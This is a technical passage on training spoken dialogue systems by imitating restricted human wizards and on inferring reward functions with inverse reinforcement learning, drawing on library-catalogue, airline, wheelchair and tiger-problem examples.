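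Stuttle and colleagues knew that their wizards couldn't use all of the machine's data, but accepted this because "our goal is to elicit varied user responses, not train a wizard algorithm". They wanted to observe how callers react when a system asks, checks or gets something wrong, and to build a statistical model of callers from those reactions. A learning program could then learn its own policy by interacting with the model, with simulated recognition errors added. For that purpose, a wizard only has to act sensibly and vary their actions, which is possible even if they read slowly and sometimes guess wrong.

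## Systems trained on wizards with restricted input

Unlike Stuttle and colleagues, a group at Columbia University and the City University of New York set out to train a system on the choices of restricted wizards. They put wizards inside a working telephone system, recorded each choice with the information the system had at that moment, and trained a new version of the system on this data.

The system took orders for the Andrew Heiskell Braille and Talking Book Library, part of New York City's public library system. Its patrons have visual or physical impairments and do most of their borrowing by phone. They receive regular lists of new books, so they usually know exactly what they want. The hard part for a machine is the catalogue, which has 71,166 titles, including some, such as *You Never Know*, that could easily be mistaken for ordinary conversation.

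### Wizard ablation

In an ablation study, researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it does. Levin and Passonneau planned to apply this idea to people by restricting wizards in steps. They wanted to compare a wizard who has only the machine's input but can respond freely, a wizard who must also choose from the system's list of dialogue acts, and the system running without a wizard.

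Suppose callers complete 80% of their orders with the free wizard, 75% with the wizard limited to the list, and 50% with the system. Limiting the wizard to the list lowers completion by only 5 points, so the list is adequate and the system is choosing badly from it. If the figures were 80%, 55% and 50%, the list would be too poor even for a person, and copying people's choices from it could raise the system's rate by at most 5 points. Levin and Passonneau planned to improve the system based on such results and then repeat all three comparisons, which makes six conditions.

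None of the six has a wizard who hears the caller, so the design can't measure how much the audio helps. Adding one would show how much worse wizards do without the audio, but not how much worse a clone trained on them would do.

Their paper was a plan and contained no results. In the library studies that followed, the wizards had both restrictions.

### Searching the catalogue with garbled text

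The library studies used voice search, which sends the recogniser's text straight to the catalogue and returns the titles with the most similar spelling. A conventional system would first work out what the caller's words mean. The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both strings. For example, "roll dwell" and "Cromwell" share the 6 characters in "ro" and "well", so the score is 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. The caller wanted *Road to Wealth*, which came third, after *Cromwell* and *Robert Lowell*.

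*Learning about Voice Search for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Passonneau, Epstein and colleagues, 2010) describes an experiment that covered only the part of a call in which the caller requests a title. The researchers left out one-word titles because wizards had found them very easy in a pilot study. Seven computer science undergraduates took turns as caller and wizard, sitting in separate rooms. Each pair met five times, and each student requested 20 titles per meeting, with 4,172 requests in total. The researchers deliberately didn't adapt the recogniser to the students or to spontaneous speech, and it got 71% of the words wrong.

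The wizard couldn't hear the caller. The screen showed the recognised words in shades of grey that reflected the recogniser's confidence in the sound. The wizard sent these words to the catalogue and got back a single strong match (46.7% of the time), two to five moderate ones (50.5%) or six to ten poor ones (2.8%). The wizard could then offer a title firmly, offer one tentatively, ask a question or give up.

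Wizards gained 1 point for a correct title and half a point for a thoughtful question, and lost 1 point for a wrong title. Before the next request began, the screen showed whether the wizard had succeeded. The student with the best score won a reward.

### Knowing that no title is right

Even with 71% of the words wrong, the search ranked the right title first in 65.2% of requests and lower on the list in another 6.3%. In the remaining 28.4%, the right title wasn't on the list, so the wizard should have asked a question or given up.

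The table shows how the seven students did as wizards. A decision was correct if the student found the title, or didn't offer one when the title wasn't there. The last column shows how often a model trained on each student's choices predicted them correctly.

| Wizard | Correct decisions | Offered the first title | Held back when no title was right | Choices predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
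| W4 | 85.5% | 70% | 64% | 75.7% |
| W5 | 81.3% | 76% | 43% | 76.2% |
| W7 | 73.5% | 76% | 14% | 73.6% |
| W1 | 73.2% | 79% | 16% | 80.4% |
| W2 | 72.1% | 74% | 10% | 78.5% |
| W3 | 69.5% | 81% | 20% | 77.4% |
| W6 | 69.5% | 86% | 3% | 85.2% |

A program that always offered the first title would have been right about 65% of the time, so W3 and W6 barely improved on it. All the students were good at finding the right title when it was on the list. Assuming they all had the same share of lists without the right title, W4 found the title about 94% of the time when it was there and W6 about 96%. W4's advantage came entirely from noticing when no title was right.

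She and W5 each saw about 170 such lists, so the difference between 64% and 43% is unlikely to be luck. But the two scored almost the same on the points the students were trying to earn, at 0.7585 and 0.7584. Which of them an engineer should copy depends on how bad it is to offer a wrong book compared with asking an unnecessary question.

The experiment's scoring gave wizards good reason to ask a question when they were unsure of a title. If a title is right with probability p, offering it earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than the half point for a question only when p is above 0.75. But most of the students offered a title nearly every time, even though they found out immediately whether they had been right. Restricting wizards' input therefore doesn't make them cautious, though it does remove an unfair advantage.

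### Predicting the wizards' choices

Passonneau and colleagues next tried to predict the choices from what the system had logged. They started with 60 features and kept 8 to 12 per model, dropping those that duplicated others or added little. Their main method was the decision tree, a series of questions about the features, ending in a predicted action. They tested each tree on data they hadn't used to train it.

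For all seven students together, the tree correctly predicted 82.2% of choices. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability for each action, correctly predicted 75.2%. These figures are less impressive than they look because one kind of choice was so common. Ligorio, Epstein and Passonneau, in *Wizards' Dialogue Strategies to Handle Noisy Speech Recognition*, report that when the right title was on the list, wizards picked it tentatively 68.7% of the time. A model that always predicted a tentative offer would therefore be right on more than two-thirds of those requests.

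Predictability is a poor guide to which wizards are worth copying. The easiest wizard to predict, W6, had the lowest accuracy and offered the first title 86% of the time. W4 was among the hardest to predict, partly because she made finer distinctions, but hers was the only tree that could predict questions.

Passonneau and colleagues trained another tree just to predict whether W4 would offer a title or ask a question. It did well on offers, with an F score of 0.91, and less well on questions, with 0.68. (An F score of 1 would mean that the model found every question and raised no false alarms.)

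According to this tree, W4 treated short and long requests differently. After a short one, she asked a question if all of the following held:

- The search had returned several titles.
- She had found at most one of the last three titles, or no word in the candidates matched.
- The acoustic score, which measures how well the sound fitted the recognised words, was low.

After a long request, the wizard asked a question when few words matched in a row, she had missed at least one of the last three titles, and either the matches were poor or the system had low confidence in what it had recognised and there was a choice of titles.

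### Scores that predict a choice and scores that justify it

The model of W4's behaviour includes the acoustic score and the system's confidence score, although she never saw either as a number. *Seeing What You Said*, an earlier report on wizards choosing between titles, has a similar result. The confidence score and the type of result the search returned contributed most to its model.

This is the imitation gap in reverse, since the machine now knows things that the wizard didn't. Let w be everything the wizard saw and remembered, and z a score hidden from the wizard. The score can't have affected the choice directly, so

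wizard(a | w, z) = wizard(a | w)

If a model had all of w in a usable form and enough data, adding z wouldn't improve its predictions. When z does help, it must be a proxy for something the wizard saw that the model's other features don't capture. For W4, this could be the grey shading she saw, which reflected acoustic confidence, or the wording of the recogniser's output. The recogniser once turned *Map of Bones* into "nah don't bones". A reader can tell that something has gone wrong, but a count of matching words can't show it, so a low acoustic score may be the model's best available substitute.

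The score is a good reason to ask a question only if it changes the probability that the title is right, given everything else the system knows. A recogniser's confidence score probably does, but we can't tell from the wizard's choices how much.

Suppose the first title on a certain kind of list is right 80% of the time. Offering it earns 0.6 points on average and asking earns 0.5, so a good wizard offers it. Now suppose the hidden score is high on half of these requests, where the title is right 95% of the time, and low on the other half, where it's right 65% of the time.

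- With a high score, offering the title earns 0.9 points.
- With a low score, offering it earns 0.3 points and asking earns 0.5.

The best policy asks only when the score is low and earns 0.7 on average. A clone that has the score as an input still offers the title every time, as the wizard did, so it earns 0.6, and more recordings won't change this.

The clone can't learn from the wizard how to use a score the wizard never saw, but it could learn that from outcomes. In this experiment, the researchers knew which title the caller was reading, so they knew the correct action for every request, whatever the wizard did. An engineer could train a model on all the system's features to predict whether the first title is right, and have the system offer that title when the probability is above 0.75. Bohus and Rudnicky did something similar when they predicted the success of each RoomLine response.

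Passonneau and colleagues come close to this idea when they suggest that, with the right training data, a system might detect missing titles as well as the best human or better. They also propose a dataset with more cases where holding back is correct. But once the correct action is known for each case, it's not clear why the system should learn from W4 at all. Her choices would still be useful for decisions with no known correct answer, such as which question to ask.

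### Whole calls

Ligorio and colleagues moved on from choosing from a list, which is one step in a call, to full conversations. They chose six wizards from nine trainees for their skill and motivation. Ten callers each made about 15 calls to every wizard, for a total of 913. A caller had to log in and then order four books: one by title, one by author, one by catalogue number and one by any of these. In a sample of 315 utterances, about 50% of the words were wrong.

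The wizards read the recogniser's text and could search with any part of it, by title, author or number. The results appeared in order of similarity, without their scores. The wizards spoke by picking from a fixed set of prompts, including 29 questions. With these questions they could ask the caller to repeat, or ask about a word in the text ("Did you say ...?"), the request in general, or the search results ("Is the book title ...?"). After six minutes a clock changed colour, and the wizard had to finish the current book and end the call.

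Title searches returned the right book 28% of the time, author searches 33%, and catalogue number searches 58%. The title figure is much lower than in the earlier experiment, although the recogniser made fewer errors. This is probably partly because wizards often tried several fragments of the same request, and each failed attempt counted. Many titles also had subtitles, which callers could leave out.

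The wizards ordered 2.45 books per call on average, and 2.26 of them were correct. They got all four right in 28% of calls and none in 17%. In *Toward Habitable Assistance from Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Epstein, Passonneau and colleagues (2011) write that the wizards identified 92% of requests. That figure matches the share of ordered books that were correct, but the wizards also gave up on many requests without ordering anything.

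Callers differed far more than wizards. The best caller got 3.26 correct books per call and the worst 0.96, while the averages for the best and worst wizards were 2.69 and 1.90. The best caller's speech was much easier for the recogniser, and he used catalogue numbers more than anyone else. Every caller spoke to every wizard, so these differences don't distort the comparison between wizards. But they mean even an excellent wizard could do little for a caller whose speech was too hard for the recogniser.

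### Two good wizards with different strategies

The two most successful wizards, WA and WB, averaged 2.69 and 2.54 correct books per call. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the two worked in very different ways.

WA rarely gave up on a book. She asked 4.09 questions per book, more than any other wizard, and searched the catalogue 2.1 times per book. If she couldn't find a title, she asked for the author, and she often asked the caller to confirm a choice. WB asked only 2.28 questions per book and moved on to the next book more often than any other wizard. When unsure, he tended to name the book and ask for the next one in the same turn, so the caller had to object if the book was wrong. Two callers said in the survey that this had confused them.

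The least successful wizards, WD and WE, tried to make sense of the text before searching. Questions about the recognised words made up 12% of WD's questions and 15% of WE's, compared with 2% of WA's and none of WB's. Asking "Did you say 'Macy'?" establishes only one word, while a search on the same text might return *Helen and Teacher: The Story of Helen Keller and Anne Sullivan Macy*, which the caller can confirm with a yes.

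"Copy the best wizard" is therefore an incomplete instruction. Training one clone on both WA and WB could produce something worse than either. Suppose that after a failed search WA always asks another question and WB always moves on, and that a certain book takes three more questions to find. WA finds it, while WB saves time for other books. A clone that chooses at random each turn between asking and moving on finds the book only one time in eight. Three times in eight, it wastes the caller's time by asking one or two questions and then giving up, which neither wizard would have done.

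The clone can avoid this if its input includes the number of questions it has already asked. In the recordings, only WA asks a question after a failed search, so once the clone had asked one, it would keep imitating WA. Treating its own words as an operator's misled the clone in the airline example, but here it would be harmless because it only keeps the clone's style consistent.

Epstein and colleagues instead assigned each kind of decision to one wizard. They used WA's choices to decide whether to search the catalogue and what to do with the results, and WB's to decide what to do when the system hadn't searched. The combined system draws on WA's persistence and WB's readiness to move on, but nobody had conducted a call that way. WA may have searched on doubtful text because she was willing to ask several questions afterwards, and the combined system might not ask them. Only a test with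 callers could show whether the parts worked together.

### The trained system

The library's original system, CheckItOut, handled a request on its own if it had one confident interpretation. Otherwise it fell back on general-purpose responses, such as asking the caller to repeat. It hung up on 20% of calls. The new version, CheckItOut+, was identical except that learned models took over when no single interpretation was confident enough and the system wasn't already responding to a known error:

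1. The *voice-search model* decides whether to search the catalogue with the recogniser's text. It learned from 3,161 of WA's decisions.
2. If the system searches, the *yes-query model* decides whether to offer the best match for confirmation or ask a question based on it. It learned from 1,159 of WA's decisions.
3. If the system doesn't search, the *no-query model* decides whether to admit that it didn't understand or ask about the text or the request. It learned from 714 of WB's decisions. After three failures in a row, the system moves on to the next book.

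In one call, the recogniser returned "for nondrivers Schuller Chapman", with low confidence in every word but the last. The system searched and asked whether the author was Fern Schumer Chapman, and the caller said yes.

All three models used logistic regression, which was about as accurate here as decision trees and support vector machines. The researchers had logged 163 features and developed their own method for choosing among them. It estimates each feature's usefulness by testing subsets, then adds features from any underrepresented category, such as recognition, search or the history of the call. Some of the chosen features were again hidden from the wizards. For instance, the yes-query model used the average and spread of the similarity scores. These are reasonable substitutes for what WA saw, since she could compare the titles with the text herself.

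Ten people made 505 calls to CheckItOut+, and ten had made 562 calls to CheckItOut under the same conditions. CheckItOut+ took 65.6 seconds per correct book, compared with 87.9 for CheckItOut. Its calls were about 13 seconds (6.2%) longer. If the time per book is total time divided by total correct books, these figures imply that callers got about 3.4 correct books per call with CheckItOut+, compared with about 2.4 with CheckItOut. Epstein and colleagues also report fewer wrong books, but the group's published accounts of this experiment are inconsistent on that point.

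By this estimate, the trained system got more correct books per call than the wizards it had learned from, and even the old system roughly matched the average wizard. The wizards' slowness helps explain this. Their calls lasted nearly six minutes on average, and 63% of them ended because of the time limit, so a program that makes similar choices instantly has time for more books.

CheckItOut+ handled real calls from start to finish and did better. A live test like this is much better evidence than a model's accuracy in predicting what wizards do. Prediction tests can't reveal the effects of covariate shift, and they count every mismatch equally, whether the system asks a slightly different question or orders the wrong book.

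The improvement also looks too large to be explained by chance differences between callers. In the wizard study, the range between the best and worst callers suggests a standard deviation of about 0.75 books per call. With that spread, the averages of two groups of ten callers would typically differ by about a third of a book by chance, while the estimated gain is one book.

It's less clear how much of the gain came from learning. Epstein and colleagues credit the learned models with at least 38% of the correct books, or about 1.3 per call by the estimate above. Some of those callers would presumably have got their book from the old system after repeating themselves. More importantly, CheckItOut+ could do things that CheckItOut couldn't, such as searching with text it had failed to interpret and asking about what it found. A hand-written rule to search for any request it couldn't interpret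 and ask about the best match might have captured much of the benefit. In Levin and Passonneau's terms, the researchers changed the list of actions and the way of choosing from it at the same time. Testing a version with the new actions and a hand-written rule would have separated the two effects.

Callers didn't prefer the new system. Their answers differed on only one of 11 survey questions, where they said they had to pay closer attention to CheckItOut+. The researchers think its persistent questions may have revealed too much of its uncertainty. Levin and Passonneau had predicted that imitating restricted wizards would improve both task success and satisfaction, but here only task success improved.

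The researchers never trained a system on wizards who could hear the callers, so the result doesn't show how much the restriction itself helped. A direct test would train two systems with the same actions and the same recogniser output as input, one on wizards who heard the callers and one on wizards who didn't, and then try both on live calls. The second system should pick up WA's habit of confirming doubtful titles, which the first should mostly miss because a wizard who heard the caller would often have known the title already.

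## Inferring the operator's goals instead of copying actions

Restricted wizards are expensive to record, but call centres already have huge numbers of recorded calls in which operators heard the callers directly. Inverse reinforcement learning might make those calls usable. The airline's operator and its machine both have to put callers on the right flight without wasting their time, and they need different actions only because the operator hears better. An engineer could therefore infer the reward from the operator's choices, then compute the best policy for a machine that gets only the recogniser's output. With the true rewards from the Boston-Austin example, that policy confirms the city and earns 9 points per call, although no operator in the recordings confirmed anything.

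A reward also remains valid when the recogniser changes. If the airline buys a recogniser that is right 98% of the time, the engineer can solve for a new policy without recording new calls, and that policy books at once.

Li, He and Williams describe the usual difficulty with learning from example dialogues. Supervised learning needs only the examples but doesn't properly account for how an action affects later turns. Reinforcement learning plans ahead but also needs something such as a reward function or a simulated caller. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would infer the reward function from the examples themselves. Whether it infers the right one depends on the assumptions made about what the operator knew.

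### A confirmation that seems to cost 6 points

Suppose the learner assumes that the operator worked from the recogniser's output, as the machine does. When the recogniser returned "Boston", the operator would then have been 80% sure of the city. The engineer knows that a right booking earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20, and wants to find c, the cost of a confirmation. At a belief of 0.80, booking at once is worth 4 points and confirming is worth 10 − c. The operator never confirms, so if operators choose the best action,

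4 ≥ 10 − c, and therefore c ≥ 6

The true cost is 1. With a cost above 6, the machine's best policy is to book the recogniser's top city on every call, which earns 4 points. The clone that takes the likeliest action did the same, so the engineer gains nothing from using IRL.

If the engineer knows the penalty for a confirmation and wants to infer the penalty for an error, the learner gets the error penalty wrong instead. Suppose a correct booking earns 10 points and a confirmation loses 1 point. Skipping the confirmation at 0.80 confidence then makes sense only if a wrong booking earns at least 5 points, since 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9. The learner would therefore rate sending a caller to the wrong city as at least half as good as sending them to the right one.

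The operator's other bookings are even harder for this learner to explain. On one call in five, the caller says "Austin", the log shows "Boston" and the operator books Austin. For someone 80% sure of Boston, booking Austin would be worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14 points, 18 less than booking Boston. Booking Austin and booking Boston can both be optimal at the same belief only if a right booking and a wrong one are worth the same.

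IRL algorithms usually avoid such absurd conclusions by allowing the demonstrator to make mistakes. A common formula makes the probability of an action proportional to

exp(β × value of the action)

where β is large for a careful demonstrator and near zero for one who acts at random. Here the operator books the recognised city four times as often as the other one, although it seems to be worth 18 points more, so β comes out at ln 4 ÷ 18, or about 0.077. That describes a very careless operator. If confirming cost 1 point, such an operator would still confirm on 54% of calls. After 300 calls without a single confirmation, the learner can be fairly sure that the true rate is below 1%, and the formula fits a rate that low only if a confirmation costs about 63 points or more. Further recordings raise the estimate.

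An engineer can spot this problem in the logs. If operators often book a city that the recogniser didn't return, and the callers accept the tickets, the operators must have known something that wasn't in the recogniser's output.

### An operator who knows the city

If the learner correctly assumes that the operator heard the city, a booking for Austin when the log has "Boston" is good evidence that the caller said Austin. The learner can also infer the operator's goal, because operators always book the city that the caller named.

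The recordings don't show how much worse a wrong booking is than a right one. An operator who knows the city will book it whether a wrong booking loses 20 points or earns 9.99. The recordings also put no upper limit on the penalty for confirming. An operator who already knows the answer gains nothing by asking, so they book at once whether confirming loses 0.01 points or 500.

Whether the machine should confirm depends on the ratio of the penalty for confirming to the difference in value between a right and a wrong booking. At a belief of 0.80, it should confirm if this ratio is below 0.2. The true ratio is 1/30, but the recordings are consistent with any positive ratio.

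Operators' slips are a poor guide to the ratio, even though people presumably make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Suppose that operators confirm needlessly on 5% of calls and book the wrong city on 0.1%. The formula above then gives a ratio of 2.94 ÷ 6.86, or about 0.43, which implies that the machine should book at once. But the formula treats slips as deliberate choices, and an operator who types "Austin" by accident hasn't weighed up the loss of 20 points and decided to risk it.

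The recordings are still useful as labels. Each booking shows which city the caller wanted, so an engineer can pair it with the recogniser's output and work out, for each confidence level, how often the caller wanted Boston when the recogniser output "Boston". The operators' better hearing helps here because it makes the labels accurate.

The engineer has to get the rest from elsewhere:

- *The relative cost of confirmations and errors.* The airline might estimate it from refunds and call times, or from callers' ratings.
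- *How callers respond to a confirmation, and how well the recogniser picks up their replies.* The example assumes that the system always recognises the answer, but operators who never confirm leave no data on this. It matters a lot for implicit confirmations, which lose much of their value if callers seldom object to errors.

When operators half-hear a caller, their choices reveal something about the penalty they attach to confirming. If an operator is 90% sure of the city and confirms it anyway, that penalty must be less than a tenth of the difference in value between a right booking and a wrong one. Nobody recorded how sure the operator was, but with a restricted wizard, the engineer can calculate how sure the wizard should have been. If a right booking is worth 30 points more than a wrong one, and the wizard confirms at 0.95 but books at once at 0.98, the penalty for confirming is between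 0.6 and 1.5 points.

### Inferring a reward from belief states

IRL for dialogue POMDPs uses this kind of reasoning. An early example is *Learning the Reward Model of Dialogue POMDPs* (Boularias, Chinaei and Chaib-Draa, 2010). *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Su, Gašić and colleagues, 2016) places that paper among studies in which a person typically chose each reply from the speech-understanding output at different noise levels, which makes the demonstrators restricted wizards.

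Chinaei and Chaib-draa (2012), in *An Inverse Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Domains*, assume that the engineer already has every part of the POMDP except the reward. Algorithms of this type work roughly as follows:

1. The algorithm runs the belief update over each recorded conversation. This gives a set of belief points, each paired with the expert's action at that belief.
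2. It writes the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as "booked the right city" and "asked for confirmation". The weights are unknown but have fixed limits, because otherwise the algorithm could enlarge them forever.
3. It starts with an arbitrary candidate policy.
4. It estimates how much reward the expert's policy and each candidate would earn from the belief points. Chinaei and Chaib-draa do this by approximating, from the recordings, how the expert's actions lead from one belief to the next.
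5. It looks for weights under which the expert's policy does at least as well as every candidate, and makes the sum of the expert's margins as large as possible.
6. It solves the POMDP with those weights, adds the resulting policy to the candidates, and returns to step 4. It stops when the new policy is about as good as the expert's.

Suppose a restricted wizard confirms the city at a belief of 0.80 and books immediately at 0.98, and only the penalty for confirming, c, is unknown. One candidate policy always books, and the other always confirms.

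- The wizard and the policy that always books differ at 0.80. The wizard's margin there is (10 − c) − 4, or 6 − c.
- The wizard and the policy that always confirms differ at 0.98. The wizard's margin there is 9.4 − (10 − c), or c − 0.6.

Neither margin may be negative, so the cost c is between 0.6 and 6. The margins add up to 5.4 for every value in that range, so step 5 doesn't determine which to use. If the sum counts every call, and 60% of calls have the higher belief, the total is largest at c = 6. If most calls have the lower belief, it is largest at c = 0.6. The estimate then depends on the mix of calls, which has nothing to do with how annoying a confirmation is. With c = 6 the machine books at any belief above 0.80, but with c = 0.6 it books only above 0.98. Recording the wizard's choices at more beliefs between 0.80 and 0.98 would narrow the range for c.

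Step 1 makes the method unsuitable for operators who hear more than the machine does, because it treats the belief calculated from the recogniser's output as the operator's own. The same assumption made a confirmation seem to lose at least 6 points.

Chinaei and Chaib-draa tested their algorithm on a healthcare dialogue POMDP whose other parts came from real conversations. They report that it learned a reward that accounts for the expert's policy. This is a modest test, because a reward can explain an expert's choices and still be wrong about decisions the expert never faced.

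### A wheelchair that has no reason to ask

A later experiment with a simpler algorithm illustrates that problem. Chinaei and Chaib-draa (2014), in *Dialogue Strategy Learning in Healthcare*, used conversations with SmartWheeler, a wheelchair that takes spoken commands. The 2,853 utterances came from eight dialogues with healthy users and nine with the elderly people the wheelchair was meant for. The speech recogniser got 13.9% of words wrong for the healthy users and 18.5% for the elderly users. For example, it transcribed "turn right a little" as "10 writer little", and the wheelchair asked the user to repeat the command.

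The researchers first grouped the utterances into intents by which words occurred together and what the user had said just before. This worked well for "10 writer little", where the model assigned a 90% probability to a small right turn. They found 11 intents, though the wheelchair had 23 actions besides asking for a repeat.

They then ran IRL on an expert strategy and learned a reward whose best strategy matched the expert's for all 11 intents. The expert strategy came from the researchers' own model, not from a person. It takes the one right action for each intent, so it always had the user's intent and never needed to ask.

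The learned reward gives 1 point for the right action and 0 for repeat requests and nearly all wrong actions. Two pairs of intents share a keyword, so the reward scores both actions in each pair the same. For instance, when the user wants a small right turn, following the right-hand wall also scores 1.

If a POMDP solver uses this reward, the wheelchair gains no immediate reward by checking an uncertain command. For example, if "drive forward" has a probability of 0.6 and "stop" has a probability of 0.4, the expected reward on that turn is 0.6 points for driving forward, 0.4 for stopping, and 0 for asking. Driving forward when the user said "stop" carries no penalty. A person designing the reward by hand would be unlikely to leave that penalty out.

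Chinaei and Chaib-draa planned to use human caregivers' strategies next. That would provide real human choices, but a caregiver who can hear the user would rarely need to ask for a repeat.

### Agreement with the expert

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Conversational Agents in a Virtual Environment* (Rojas-Barahona and Cerisara, 2014) did use human operators. Seven wizards played characters in a French educational game. The data contained 1,250 dialogues. Su and colleagues cite this study too as an example of wizards working from noisy speech-understanding output, but it was about a chatbot and did not address speech recognition.

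A Bayesian method seems well suited to this game because it is hard to write down a reward for a character who should be both helpful and fun to talk to. The method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards and gives more weight to those under which the wizards' choices look good. The researchers explored this distribution by changing one reward at a time and re-solving the whole decision problem after each change, which took about a week for the largest of the game's 12 dialogues.

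They scored the learned policy by the share of the wizards' choices it failed to match, which ranged from 64% at best to 89% at worst. In eight of the 12 dialogues, the method did better than both random rewards and a simpler way of estimating rewards. The learned characters gave information and help when players asked, but they usually failed to end the conversation and sometimes repeated themselves.

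Some of this may be a different kind of imitation gap. The wizards followed the whole conversation, while the learner received only five facts about it, such as the last goal the player had asked about and whether the player had asked for help.

Agreement with the operator is also the wrong measure when the operator could hear more than the machine. In the Boston-Austin example, the best policy for the machine confirms on every call, so it never matches the operator's first action. The clone that takes the most likely action matches the operator 80% of the time but earns less than half as much reward.

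### Inferring what the demonstrator knew

A demonstrator's actions can also reveal how the environment works. Someone who asks a caller to repeat every number may know that the line is bad. *Apprenticeship Learning for Model Parameters of Partially Observable Environments* (Makino and Takeuchi, 2012) uses such clues to estimate the unknown parameters of a POMDP. For each possible set of parameter values, the method computes the best policy, then checks how well the values explain both the expert's actions and the observations that followed.

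They tested this on a version of the problem with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening deducted 1 point and gave the right answer 85% of the time. The learner didn't know this accuracy, the penalty for meeting the tiger or how often the tiger was behind each door. It saw 100 steps of an expert's play, or about 22 rounds.

The best version of the method produced policies that averaged 1.09 points per step, compared with 1.15 for the expert. Two methods that used only the observations and ignored what the expert's choices implied averaged −0.13 and −8.58. The new method also estimated the 100-point penalty for meeting the tiger, typically to within about 20 points.

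This was possible because the expert had to listen too. An expert who listens a second time before opening a door reveals how bad the tiger is relative to the penalty for listening, and the learner knew that penalty. In Vuorio and colleagues' version of the problem, the expert already knows where the tiger is, so its actions don't reveal this.

Makino and Takeuchi also simulated a ticket machine with three place names and an unreliable recogniser. The simulation had 15 unknown quantities, including how often callers wanted each route, how they phrased their requests and how often the recogniser made errors. After 300 steps of demonstration, the method produced significantly better policies than one that used only the observations, though they were not as good as the expert's. The experts in both tests were programs that knew every parameter, received the same observations as the learner,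 and made mistakes according to the exponential formula that the learner assumed. Human operators won't match those assumptions as closely.

If the operator hears more than the machine, this method would make a new error. Suppose the learner is given the penalties, 1 point for a confirmation and 20 for a wrong booking, but not the recogniser's accuracy. An operator who never confirms seems to be at least 96.7% sure of the city every time, so the learner would infer that the recogniser is excellent. The same recordings can therefore make confirmations look heavily penalised, wrong bookings look harmless or the recogniser look accurate, depending on which quantity the engineer leaves the learner to estimate.

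### When wizards choose badly

Restricted wizards avoid these errors because the engineer knows what they saw. Su and colleagues object that collecting such data is costly and that "there is no reason to suppose that a human wizard is acting optimally", especially when there is a lot of noise.

Chinaei and Chaib-draa's comparison in *Application of Hidden Topic Markov Model on Dialogues* seems to support the second point. They built a POMDP from Williams and Young's 144 dialogues with restricted wizards and set its reward by hand: 50 points for a successful dialogue, −50 for a failed one and −1 per turn. The computed policy scored higher than the wizards at all three levels of noise, but lower without noise. However, the policy was scored on simulated conversations, while the wizards dealt with real callers. The model also reduced what callers might want to three topics: places to visit,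 transport and food. A policy will naturally do well in a simplified world it was optimised for, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good the wizards were.

The library experiment provides better evidence because its scoring rule fixed the wizards' true reward, including half a point for a thoughtful question. A wizard who always offered the first title on the list would earn about 0.3 points per request. A learner given only this average, and assuming that the wizard chose well, would infer that a question is worth at most 0.3 points. Some wizards behaved almost like this, while W4 asked far more questions when no title was right. A learner would therefore infer different rewards from different wizards, although they were all scored by the same rule.

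The exponential formula doesn't solve this problem. It assumes that operators make worse mistakes less often, but most of the library wizards kept making the same mistake, which a learner would interpret as a preference. A slow channel causes a similar problem. When a wizard skips a confirmation to save ten seconds, the learner infers that confirmations should be avoided, even though the machine could ask immediately.

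The engineer doesn't have to record wizards at high noise. A system that copies the wizard's actions needs examples of every situation it will meet, but a reward inferred from calls on a good line also applies on a bad one. The most informative calls are those where the wizard is close to indifferent about whether to confirm, which in the airline example happens at a belief of about 0.967. A confirmation at 0.80 shows only that the penalty for confirming is less than 6 points, while one at 0.95 shows that it is less than 1.5. Quiet calls are therefore more useful, and people are also most likely to choose well on them.

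This only works if wizards can tell 95% from 98%, which is hard to do from a glance at grey words on a screen. An engineer could show the wizard the probability as a number and allow plenty of time, but it might then be simpler to ask the airline's managers how many needless confirmations they would accept to avoid one wrong booking.

The objection about cost is also weaker if the engineer needs to estimate only one or two numbers in the reward. Makino and Takeuchi point out that learning a reward takes far fewer demonstrations than learning a policy directly, because planning can derive the policy from the reward. Still, 1,250 dialogues weren't enough for the game characters, whose rewards had a separate value for each of up to 432 situations.

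Ordinary calls would address both of Su and colleagues' complaints, since they are cheap to collect and an operator who can hear the caller usually makes the right choice. But they don't show how undesirable a confirmation is.

### Supplying the missing cost

Vuorio and colleagues accept this limit and ask the designer to supply the missing information. Vuorio and colleagues write that the problem would not be solvable without some prior information about the cost of exploring, meaning actions such as listening at the doors or confirming a city. Their method has three stages:

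1. It infers a probability distribution over rewards from the demonstrations, treating the expert as someone who knew the hidden fact. In the tiger problem, it learns that the expert wants the gold. The expert never listens and never meets the tiger, so IRL can penalise both equally.
2. It rescales the rewards to a range that the designer has chosen, then replaces the reward for listening with the designer's own estimate. This is a probability distribution over k, where listening is worth k times the best possible reward.
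3. It computes the policy with the highest expected reward for an agent that doesn't know the hidden fact and has to work it out from what it observes. The agent never sees any rewards while learning or acting.

The expert's knowledge matters in the first stage even when there is nothing to explore. In one test, the expert had to pass through one of two places to reach a reward of 2 points. One place carried a 1-point penalty, and the expert avoided it whenever the other was open, but the other was closed 90% of the time. A learner that ignored which routes were open inferred rewards that led to a worse policy, while one that took this into account matched the policy trained on the true rewards. A learner could make the same mistake in a call centre if operators sent most callers to a slow department because the fast one was usually closed.

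In the tiger problem, the policy depended on the designer's estimate of k. When k was close to 1, listening seemed almost as good as finding the gold, so the agent listened many times and nearly always chose the right door. At exactly 1, it never stopped listening. With lower values, it listened less and made more mistakes. The true value was −0.1, since the agent lost 1 point for listening and gained 10 for finding the gold.

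The researchers then tried a maze that the agent saw as an image. Without the designer's estimate, the agent began by picking a door at random. With a suitable estimate, it did about as well as an agent trained on a reward written by hand. A range of values worked, but values outside that range made the agent listen too much or too little.

The airline example shows why a rough estimate can be enough. For a single decision, only the average of the designer's estimate matters. Suppose the designer thinks a confirmation reduces the score by between 0 and 4 points, with every value equally likely. The average is 2, so the machine confirms whenever its belief is below 0.933, instead of the correct 0.967. At a belief of 0.80, it therefore confirms and earns 9 points per call, as it would with the correct value. Between the two thresholds it books when it should confirm, but this never loses more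 than 1 point per call.

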